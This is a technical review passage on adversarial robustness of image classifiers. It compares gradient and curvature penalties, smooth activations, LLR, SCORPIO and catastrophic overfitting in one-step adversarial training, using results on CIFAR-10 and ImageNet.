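$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225, the standard deviation used to rescale the pixels. They started from an ordinary pretrained network and continued for 100 passes through the training set. The adversarially trained network started from a pretrained network too. They tested both with AutoAttack.

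| Radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.78% | 77.20% | −0.58 |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% | 4.54 |

Training with the penalty needs five passes through the network per batch instead of eight, and took 1.85 seconds per batch instead of 2.94. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds.

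Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The first-order formula would give both terms the same weight. If the penalty uses derivatives with respect to rescaled pixels, the original weights correspond to a radius of 6/255 and the new ones to about 9/255. The network became more robust at 4/255 when it trained for a nominal radius more than twice as large. This would make sense if the first-order term underestimates the loss increase, although a stronger penalty often raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy in any case.

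They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network trained with the gradient penalty had 39.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 42.05%. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

That baseline is weak, however. According to the published table, it was trained at a radius of 4/255, half the test radius. Yu and colleagues report 51.37% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.23% on clean images for an adversarially trained ReLU network of similar size. Their AutoAttack result is almost 12 points above that of the gradient-penalised network, so the difference of 2.45 points understates how far gradient penalties are behind good adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The larger gap does not isolate the effect of omitting the attack, because their training method was also more elaborate.

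Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that small gradients contribute more to robustness than researchers had thought. Their penalty also lowered the curvature at unperturbed images as much as adversarial training did, so the result does not show that curvature is unimportant.

Properties of the gradient other than its size also matter. In another experiment, a Swin network was trained to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without a penalty on the gradient's length. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. A second network was trained to align only the gradient's absolute values with the edges. It met this condition at the training images, with gradients that resembled edges but changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust.

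### How the gap changes with the radius

In the Swin experiment, the gap between the two methods grows almost fourfold when the radius doubles from 2/255 to 4/255. A neglected higher-order term would have this effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested larger radii with 100 steps of PGD, and the gap kept growing but stayed below ten points up to 32/255. It must eventually close, since a large enough perturbation can fool any network.

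The FOAR results seem to contradict this pattern. Ma and colleagues attacked their networks with each of AutoAttack's four components at three perturbation sizes. Under the strongest component, a targeted version of PGD, FOAR was behind by 13.2 points at 4/255, 12.7 at 6/255 and 11.4 at 8/255, but it was already 14.8 points behind on clean images. To separate robustness from clean accuracy, the next table shows each network's accuracy under attack divided by its clean accuracy.

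| Experiment | Radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, ImageNet | 1/255 | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| | 2/255 | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| | 4/255 | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| | 8/255 | 45.4% | 64.5% |
| FOAR, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| | 6/255 | 56.1% | 61.6% |
| | 8/255 | 41.9% | 48.4% |

The rows for Finlay and Oberman use their stronger penalty and the network they adversarially trained at 8/255. By this measure, the gap grows with the radius in all three experiments. For FOAR, it roughly doubles between 4/255 and 8/255.

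The widening gap is consistent with a neglected higher-order term but is weak evidence for one. If two networks have similar clean accuracy and one is less robust for any reason, their accuracies will separate as the radius grows from zero. The adversarially trained networks in the table also had an advantage at the largest radius in each experiment, because they had trained at that radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255.

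Other differences between the methods could contribute. A penalty may keep gradients small on training images but not on test images. Some of the reduction may also occur on images that the network misclassifies anyway, as in the gradient-penalised Swin network. The optimiser may also fail to reach a good solution, which would worsen results at every radius.

Moving the penalty to another point tests the higher-order explanation more directly. If the trouble is that the gradient changes between the original image and the attacked one, penalising it part of the way along the attack should help. Ma and colleagues tried three positions for FOAR, with these results at 8/255:

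| Point where FOAR takes the derivatives | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 74.43% | 23.65% |
| Random nearby point | 73.96% | 24.71% |
| Point reached by one attack step | 65.84% | 32.28% |

Moving the input in a random direction gained about one point, while moving it along the attack gained almost nine. This fits the higher-order explanation, because a random direction is unlikely to align with the directions in which the loss curves most. However, if FOAR follows the same procedure as the paper's second-order method, it also minimises the ordinary loss at the moved input. The attack step would then make FOAR partly a form of adversarial training, which may account for some of the larger gain.

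Random noise had a similar effect on the Swin network. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images before computing the penalty, robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Penalising the gradient at images attacked by PGD gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone. But they started that run from the adversarially trained network and trained for only one pass through the data, so the robustness came mostly from the earlier training.

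A newer method replaces the attack with a different penalty. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds a few directions to which the network responds most strongly and penalises along those, without computing any derivative with respect to the input. For inputs with 784 pixel values, seven directions were enough to account for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training takes about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. The argument for the method applies to perturbations that are small relative to the input, and the paper reports a substantial difference from multi-step adversarial training when the attacker can make large perturbations.

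### Smooth activation functions

The choice of activation function can matter far more than the radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, smooth functions with a similar overall shape. This destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three passes through the data and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for another 50 passes, either with a gradient penalty or against three-step PGD. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

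| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. With either smooth function, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training.

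One possible explanation is that smooth activations lower the curvature. Without the kinks of a ReLU network, the gradient changes more gradually, so the first-order formula would be accurate over a longer distance.

It is also possible that smoothness mainly makes the penalty trainable. To reduce the penalty, gradient descent needs to know how the input gradient changes with the network's weights. Consider a single unit with input x and output vσ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function. Its slope with respect to x, and the derivative of that slope with respect to b, are

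$$vw\,\sigma'(wx+b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad vw\,\sigma''(wx+b)$$

For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. Shifting b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its slope, but the derivative does not reflect this. Gradient descent can still flatten the unit by shrinking v or w, which weakens the unit wherever it is active. With a smooth activation, σ″ is generally not zero, so training can also reduce the slope by adjusting b. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, pointing out that the penalty is not differentiable for ReLU networks, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

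The clean accuracies support the second explanation. The ReLU network's clean accuracy fell to 16.94%, but if it had learned small gradients and the only problem had been curvature away from the images, it should have classified clean images well and failed only under attack. Under AutoAttack, it kept 40% of its clean accuracy, while the GELU network kept 50%. If the ReLU network had matched the GELU network's clean accuracy and still kept 40% of it, its robust accuracy would have been about 24%, so most of the 23-point difference in robust accuracy comes from the failure on clean images. This calculation is approximate, because the few images the ReLU network classified correctly were probably easy ones.

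Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had to use an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low learning rate at the start. Otherwise, performance collapsed in the same way once the penalty was strong enough to compete with adversarial training. They suggest this may be another reason earlier work had little success.

Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their finite difference may have helped, since a step of non-zero length can cross kinks that an exact derivative misses. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained ReLU networks successfully with exact derivatives, but tested them at a much smaller radius. The ResNet-50's collapse is therefore evidence about only one architecture and one training recipe, with a strong penalty on ImageNet.

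An experiment could separate the two explanations by making a smooth activation gradually sharper. The function x/(1 + e^(−αx)) is SiLU when α is 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows, and its largest second derivative is α/2. If low curvature matters more, a gradient penalty should become steadily less effective as α increases. If trainability matters more, the penalty should keep working until the function is so sharp that its second derivative is almost zero at nearly every input.

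Yu and colleagues varied α in this way, but with adversarial training instead of a gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, the best setting of the adjustable function, with a maximum second derivative of 7, reached 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. GELU, whose maximum is about 0.8, reached 51.69%, close to ReLU's 51.37%. SiLU reached 48.08%, worse than ReLU, although its maximum is only 0.5. They ran each setting of the adjustable function once, so small differences may be due to chance.

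A less curved activation function therefore does not by itself make an adversarially trained network more robust. SiLU was 3.3 points worse than ReLU in these experiments and 1.8 points better in the ResNet-50 experiment on ImageNet. Both differences are small compared with the 23 points that smooth activations added under the gradient penalty. Adversarial training does not rely on the first-order formula, so these results do not rule out the curvature explanation. But together with the collapse in clean accuracy, they make trainability the more likely cause of most of the gain.

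## Training with penalties on curvature or nonlinearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature makes networks robust or is only a by-product of adversarial training. They trained networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. The penalty should make these networks robust if low curvature produces robustness, and should have little effect otherwise.

A clean test of whether lower curvature makes a network robust should lower the curvature without also shrinking the gradient or training on perturbed images, because either of those could produce robustness by itself. Most published methods do at least one of them.

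### CURE

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, curvature regularisation (CURE), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian. This sum is large if the loss bends strongly in any direction, upward or downward. It equals the sum of the squared entries of H, but nobody can compute 9.4 million entries for every training image. Random vectors offer a way round this. If the components of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

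$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \mathrm{trace}(H^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

As before, a difference of gradients over a step h approximates Hz. However, a good average needs many random directions, and most of that work would be wasted, because few directions are strongly curved. Since the gradient is fairly well aligned with the most curved one, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction, the signs of the gradient scaled to unit length:

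$$z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|}$$

Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. They chose the signs because their attacks limit the change to each pixel. The factor 1/h² disappears into the penalty's weight w, and the training objective becomes

$$L(x) + w\,\|\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2$$

CURE and FGSM both move the image along the signs of the gradient. One-step adversarial training with FGSM then lowers the loss at the new point, while CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at the original image.

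They started from ordinary pretrained networks and trained them with this objective for 20 passes through the data. The step h grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes and then stayed there. The weight w was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 1.5 moves each pixel by 6.9/255, most of the way to the attack radius of 8/255. (The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would change each pixel by less than 3% of one brightness level, so the smaller range is more plausible.)

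The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

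CURE achieved 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, it raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Although CURE penalises curvature along only one direction per image, the estimated sum of all squared eigenvalues fell during training while robust accuracy rose.

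Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because adversarial training also controls higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or because they chose w and h poorly. Qin and colleagues later retrained both methods on a WideResNet with softplus activations and a better learning-rate schedule, then attacked the old and new networks with their strongest attack. Accuracy under this attack rose from 37.57% to 45.43% for CURE and from 44.54% to 48.79% for adversarial training. The gap shrank from 7.0 points to 3.4, so about half of the original gap seems to have come from the training recipe.

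Mustafa and colleagues argue that penalising curvature along the gradient can miss strong curvature in other directions. In an undefended MNIST network, they compared the length of Hz along the gradient with its maximum over all unit vectors, which they found by gradient ascent. The value along the gradient was often much smaller. However, they used the Hessian of a score margin, whereas CURE uses the Hessian of the loss, whose strongest curvature tends to lie closer to the gradient.

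CURE also shrinks gradients, which is a more serious problem for the causal argument. When the network classifies an image confidently and correctly, the gradient at the image is close to zero, and the penalty reduces to the squared gradient length at x + hz. CURE then acts as a gradient penalty a short distance along the attack. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CURE reduced the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.86, exactly as much as their gradient penalty did. It also left a higher normalised curvature, 116 against 89 for the gradient penalty. CURE's results therefore show that a network can become robust without training on attacked images, but not that lower curvature alone is responsible.

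### LLR

CURE measures the change in the gradient over one step in one direction. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole allowed region for the point where the loss is least linear. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) follows from the bound |g·δ| + γ on how much a perturbation δ can change the loss, where γ is the largest error of the linear prediction within the radius. They penalise both parts:

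$$a\,L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|g\cdot\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}|$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error, and a, λ and μ are weights. To cover every perturbation, the last term would have to be the maximum of |g·δ|, which is ε times the gradient's dual norm. LLR instead uses the value at δ_LLR, which can be smaller.

Each training update takes four steps:

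1. Draw a random perturbation within the radius for each image in the batch.
2. Change it by several steps of gradient ascent on the linearisation error, projecting it back into the allowed region after each step.
3. Compute the clean loss, the linearisation error and the gradient term at the final perturbation.
4. Update the weights to reduce the weighted sum of these three quantities.

LLR therefore still needs an inner maximisation, and each inner step takes about as much computation as a PGD step. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 inner steps, more than the seven Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. On ImageNet, two steps were enough at a radius of 4/255.

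The next table compares methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same WideResNet and softplus activations. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The untargeted attack raises the logit of whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The multi-targeted attack, the paper's strongest, targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. Both attacks use 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

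| Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training beats LLR under the untargeted attack but loses 5.2 points under a stronger attack, compared with 1.9 for LLR. A deeper WideResNet trained with LLR reached 52.81% under the multi-targeted attack. A published TRADES network of a different size reached 52.58%, so on CIFAR-10 LLR roughly matched the best methods of 2019.

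The advantage was larger on ImageNet, where Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks and ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 images. The denoising network is adversarially trained and has extra layers that filter its internal features.

| Radius | Training | Inner steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| | Denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
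| | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| | Denoising network | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

On ImageNet, at a perturbation size of 4/255, LLR's accuracy under attack was 7.3 percentage points higher than adversarial training's, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 TPU cores. The multi-targeted attack would have taken days to try all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the evaluation used a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, the multi-targeted attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than that of LLR models, so the weaker attack probably did not favour LLR on ImageNet.

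LLR lost its advantage at 16/255. All three networks had below 8% accuracy under attack, and LLR also had much lower clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect the radius is too large. In one attacked photograph of a bobsled, the perturbation erased the kerb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background, so people would notice the change. Linearity is also harder to achieve over a larger region. If the remainder is quadratic, keeping γ the same at four times the radius requires one sixteenth of the curvature.

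LLR is not a clean test of nonlinearity as a cause, because it trains on perturbed images. On ImageNet at 4/255, the weights were a = 3, λ = 3 and μ = 6. Where the loss at δ_LLR is above the linear prediction, the objective becomes

$$3L(x) + 3\big[L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\big] + 6|g\cdot\delta| \;=\; 3L(x+\delta) - 3g\cdot\delta + 6|g\cdot\delta|$$

with δ short for δ_LLR. The clean loss cancels, leaving the loss at a perturbed image and a gradient penalty. This is adversarial training with a different rule for choosing the perturbation, plus a penalty on the slope.

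LLR differs more from adversarial training where the loss at the perturbed image is below the linear prediction. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point its attack reaches, even if the loss stays high elsewhere in the region. LLR penalises such a dip, because γ uses the absolute value of the error. This may explain the results when Qin and colleagues limited both methods to two inner steps on CIFAR-10 and removed LLR's gradient term. The adversarially trained network had 0% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, while the LLR network had 44.50%, with 90.46% on clean images. LLR's inner search still has to find the nonlinearity, and with one inner step LLR reached only 1.60% under attack.

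### Training on a quadratic model of the attack

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, use curvature to choose the perturbation. Their method, SCORPIO, looks for the perturbation v that maximises the quadratic model

$$Q(v) = g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

They solve this approximately with the Frank–Wolfe method. Under the max norm, each round computes the slope of the quadratic model, g + Hv, and finds the corner of the cube it points to, ε sign(g + Hv). The perturbation then moves toward that round's corner, going all the way in the first round, two thirds of the way in the second and half of the way in the third. It never leaves the cube, so projection is unnecessary. The training penalty is the increase in the true loss at the resulting point, L(x + v) − L(x).

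On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SCORPIO with three rounds reached 48.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on the classification margin, compared with 49.9% for ten-step adversarial training, 22.4% for CURE and 7.1% for a gradient penalty. All four had clean accuracy between 81% and 83%. SCORPIO computes four gradients to find each perturbation, while the adversarial training computes ten.

These results seem to favour the second-order model, but the method is very close to ordinary adversarial training. SCORPIO estimates the slope of the quadratic model by a finite difference:

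$$g + Hv \;\approx\; g + \frac{\nabla L(x+hv) - g}{h}$$

If h = 1, the right-hand side is the true gradient at the perturbed image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used h = 1.05 in this experiment and gave the penalty a weight of 1.05, so the full objective was 1.05 L(x + v) − 0.05 L(x), almost exactly the loss at the perturbed image. In effect, they trained against a short attack that followed nearly true gradients. A variant that measures gradients on both sides of the image does not reduce to the true gradient in this way. It reached 47.2%, but its penalty still uses the loss at a perturbed image.

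The low figure for CURE should also be read with caution, because it is 14 points below the original ResNet-18 result at almost the same clean accuracy. The attack on the margin does not explain the gap, since CURE had only 23.0% accuracy under an attack on the ordinary loss. CURE probably depends heavily on the training recipe, as the retraining by Qin and colleagues also suggests.

Attacks that maximise only the quadratic model of the loss give more direct evidence about curvature. Under the Euclidean norm, they were about as effective as PGD against networks trained with adversarial training, CURE or SCORPIO, but much weaker against ordinary networks. Maximising the quadratic model therefore seems to give good attack directions on robust networks, whose losses are smoother.

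### When a linear loss can be steep

A steep linear loss has zero curvature and zero γ, so a penalty on either quantity seems to need a gradient term as well. The earlier bound of Qin and colleagues suggests that penalizing γ alone can be enough for cross-entropy, but only if an approximation error is small. A simpler argument avoids the approximation and uses only the fact that cross-entropy is never negative.

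Suppose the linear formula predicts that the loss rises by g·δ when the attacker adds δ. It then predicts an equal fall for −δ, and the true loss there can exceed the prediction by at most γ. Since the true loss cannot be negative,

$$L(x) - g\cdot\delta + \gamma \;\ge\; 0$$

for every allowed δ. Taking the δ with the largest g·δ gives

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_* \;\le\; L(x) + \gamma$$

A loss that is nearly linear across the region can therefore be steep only at an image where it is already high. Since the worst-case loss is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖_* + γ, it is also at most 2L(x) + 2γ. If the clean loss and γ are both 0.01, the gradient term is at most 0.02, much less than the 0.14 allowed by the earlier bound for the same γ.

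Experiments without the gradient term fit this argument. Removing the term lowered LLR's accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Both results are still above adversarial training, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. The larger drop on ImageNet may come from higher clean losses because, with a thousand classes, more images have a loss high enough to permit a steep slope. A two-step search may also miss the largest linearisation error.

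The inequality requires γ to be small over the whole region, so it gives no guarantee for methods that lower the curvature only at the image. It is also of little use if the loss is still far from linear after training.

### Changing curvature and gradient size separately

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to a clean test by building low curvature into the network. They began with a bound that does not depend on the training images. If a one-dimensional network applies f₁ and then f₂, the chain rule gives

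$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1' + \frac{f_1''}{f_1'}$$

The normalised curvature of the whole network is therefore at most the sum of the layers' normalised curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A similar bound holds in higher dimensions, so a network with gently curved activations and limited slopes in its linear layers cannot have high normalised curvature anywhere.

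Their low-curvature network uses an activation function called centred softplus:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1+e^{\beta a}}{2}$$

The new activation approaches ReLU when β is large and the straight line a/2 when β is close to zero. Training learns β for each layer and penalises large values. The network also fixes the largest slope of the convolutional and fully connected layers at one, and learns a penalised limit on the slope of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals. In separate tests, either the new activation or the batch normalisation limit was enough to lower the curvature of a ResNet-18, but fixing only the slopes of the convolutional layers did not help.

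This penalty uses no attacked images and leaves gradients about as large as before. Networks were trained with it, with a gradient penalty, with both and with neither, so the effects can be separated. The table gives averages over CIFAR-100 test images and accuracies under PGD at two Euclidean radii.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
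| Ordinary | 19.7 | 270.9 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Lowering the curvature alone gained about two points, although it brought normalised curvature almost down to that of an adversarially trained network. The gradient penalty gained more than 20 points at either radius. Low curvature helped more once the gradients were small, adding 4.6 points to the gradient-penalised network at radius 0.2 but only 1.6 to the ordinary one. The higher-order part of the loss increase would produce this pattern, because it matters more over longer distances and when the first-order part is small.

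These results are evidence against the claim that low curvature alone makes a network robust, at least at these radii. They do not show how much low curvature contributes at the usual benchmark radius of 8/255 per pixel. A perturbation of that size can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, almost nine times the larger radius here, and curvature should matter more at that distance.

The combined network also has similar gradients to the adversarially trained one and much lower normalised curvature, yet it is slightly less robust. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD gave the same ranking, with 52.5% for the combined network and 55.2% for adversarial training. As in the comparison of the two Swin networks, average derivatives at the test images do not fully predict robustness.

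Adding a gradient penalty to CURE raised its accuracy under that attack from 50.1% to 60.8%, which was higher than with adversarial training. However, its clean accuracy fell to 74.2%, compared with 75.5% for adversarial training. This does not prove the combination is better in general, because the adversarial training used only three PGD steps at radius 0.1.

Building in low curvature takes less computation than measuring it during training. One pass through the data took about 100 seconds for an ordinary network, 160 for the low-curvature network, 270 with a gradient penalty and 350 with both. CURE and three-step adversarial training each took about 500, so CURE is faster than adversarial training only when the latter uses more than three steps. In experiments on explanations of image classifications, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* likewise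 found that training with explicit curvature-related penalties was about four times slower than ordinary training.

### Penalties derived from guarantees

For each wrong class, the Cross-Hölder penalty of Mustafa and colleagues adds the gradient norm of the score margin to a multiple of the largest value of ‖Hv‖ over unit vectors v, where H is the Hessian. A short gradient ascent, ten steps in their experiments, finds v using exact Hessian-vector products. The search varies only the direction v at the original image, so it never evaluates the network on a perturbed image.

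For large perturbations on MNIST, networks trained with the penalty were more robust than those trained with a gradient penalty alone or with adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, they were again more robust than networks trained with the gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better up to a perturbation size of 4. The comparison with the gradient penalty supports adding a curvature term, though only for simple images. Because the penalty controls the Hessian only at the training images, it does not certify that the trained networks are robust.

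Singla and Feizi penalise a curvature bound that holds for every input. They compute it from the norms of the weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. After training, the same bound helps certify that no perturbation within a given radius can change a prediction.

On MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 54.2% to 83.5% for a two-layer network and from 0% to 89.6% for a four-layer one. These networks trained without adversarial examples, so low curvature can produce provable robustness by itself. But the rise from 0% exaggerates the change in the network, because a lower curvature bound also tightens the certificate. Some images may have been robust without the penalty, even though the certificate could not prove it. The penalty also raised the four-layer network's average certified radius from 0.20 to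 0.41 under a separate certificate that does not use this curvature bound.

Training on attacked images as well gave certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% at the larger radius of 1.58 for networks with two, three and four layers. Two earlier methods for training certifiable networks reached at most 45%. Certified accuracy falls with depth because the bound multiplies norms across layers and becomes very loose for deep networks. The main comparison leaves out CIFAR-10 because shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on it. Mustafa and colleagues add that the Hessian norm varies widely between images, so a single limit for all images is unnecessarily strict for most.

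### Comparison with current adversarial training

The published results for CURE and LLR predate AutoAttack, so a comparison with current networks is only approximate. LLR's best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 52.81% under the multi-targeted attack at 8/255. The 98 networks in Bunzel's 2026 list average 53.44% under AutoAttack at the same radius, and the best reaches 75.28%. Much of the gap between LLR and the best network may come from larger networks, more training data and better recipes, so it does not measure how LLR would perform with the same resources.

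Network size is only part of the explanation, because in 2026 Yu and colleagues reached 54.79% under AutoAttack by adversarially training a smaller network with a carefully chosen activation function. CURE and LLR were both faster than the adversarial training of their time, and LLR was also more accurate on ImageNet, but these results do not show an advantage over current adversarial training.

*SORA* (2026), which still describes adversarial training as a leading defence, uses curvature to choose the attack's step size instead of penalising it. During training, it compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after a step. Suppose that a fraction v of the original slope remains after a step of length α₀. If the loss is quadratic along that direction and v is below one, the loss peaks at

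$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

SORA averages v over recent batches and uses this formula, with an upper limit, to set the range of step sizes for the next batch. Steps get longer when the loss is nearly linear and shorter when it bends downward. SORA gets both slopes from gradients that one-step adversarial training already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

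## How one-step adversarial training collapses

Adversarial training with FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so it is much faster than training against PGD. It can work for many passes through the data, but then the network can lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a single pass, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting.

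### One step is exact only for a linear loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that one FGSM step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the allowed cube. FGSM training therefore relies on the same linear approximation as a gradient penalty. The two methods differ when the loss is curved, because a gradient penalty reduces the slope at the original image, while FGSM training reduces the loss at one corner of the cube.

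A network can keep the loss at that corner low by bending the loss surface between the original image and the corner. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step that an attacker has taken, and suppose the loss is 12t(1 − t) above its starting value. The slope at the original image is 12, so the first-order formula predicts an increase of 12 for the full step, but the true increase is zero. Halfway along the step, the loss is 3 higher than at the start, so the correct class has a probability of at most 5%. FGSM training does not penalize this hump, but a gradient penalty would, because the slope at the original image is steep.

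The local linearity measure γ limits how much a stronger attack can gain over FGSM. The worst-case loss and the loss at the FGSM point are both within γ of the first-order estimate, so every allowed perturbation δ satisfies

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \le 2\gamma$$

No attack can push the loss more than 2γ above the value that FGSM reaches, so a network can resist FGSM and fail against PGD only if γ is large. When PGD makes the network misclassify an image, the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the loss on that image under FGSM is 0.1, γ must be about 0.3 or more.

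### What happens during the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM perturbations of size 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as strong as the multi-step attack. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

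After a collapse, FGSM can make images easier to classify. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) reports an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 with 84.9% accuracy on clean images, 90.8% under FGSM and 9.1% under 20-step PGD.

Whether FGSM training collapses depends on the radius and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reprints ImageNet results in which an FGSM-trained ResNet-50 had 25.86% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but 0.08% at 6/255. On MNIST, Huang and colleagues saw no collapse at a radius of 0.1, where accuracy under PGD was 97.1% after FGSM training and 97.4% after PGD training. A dependence on radius is expected, because FGSM works only while the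 loss is close to linear.

Qin and colleagues tested how many attack steps training needs. They trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD and measured γ on the training images throughout. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under their multi-targeted attack.

| Steps in training | Approximate γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
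| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

When the number of steps increases from two to four, γ falls about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rises from zero to almost its final value. Clean accuracy barely reveals the failure because it changes by only a few points. Two steps are no better than one, so the collapse is not unique to FGSM.

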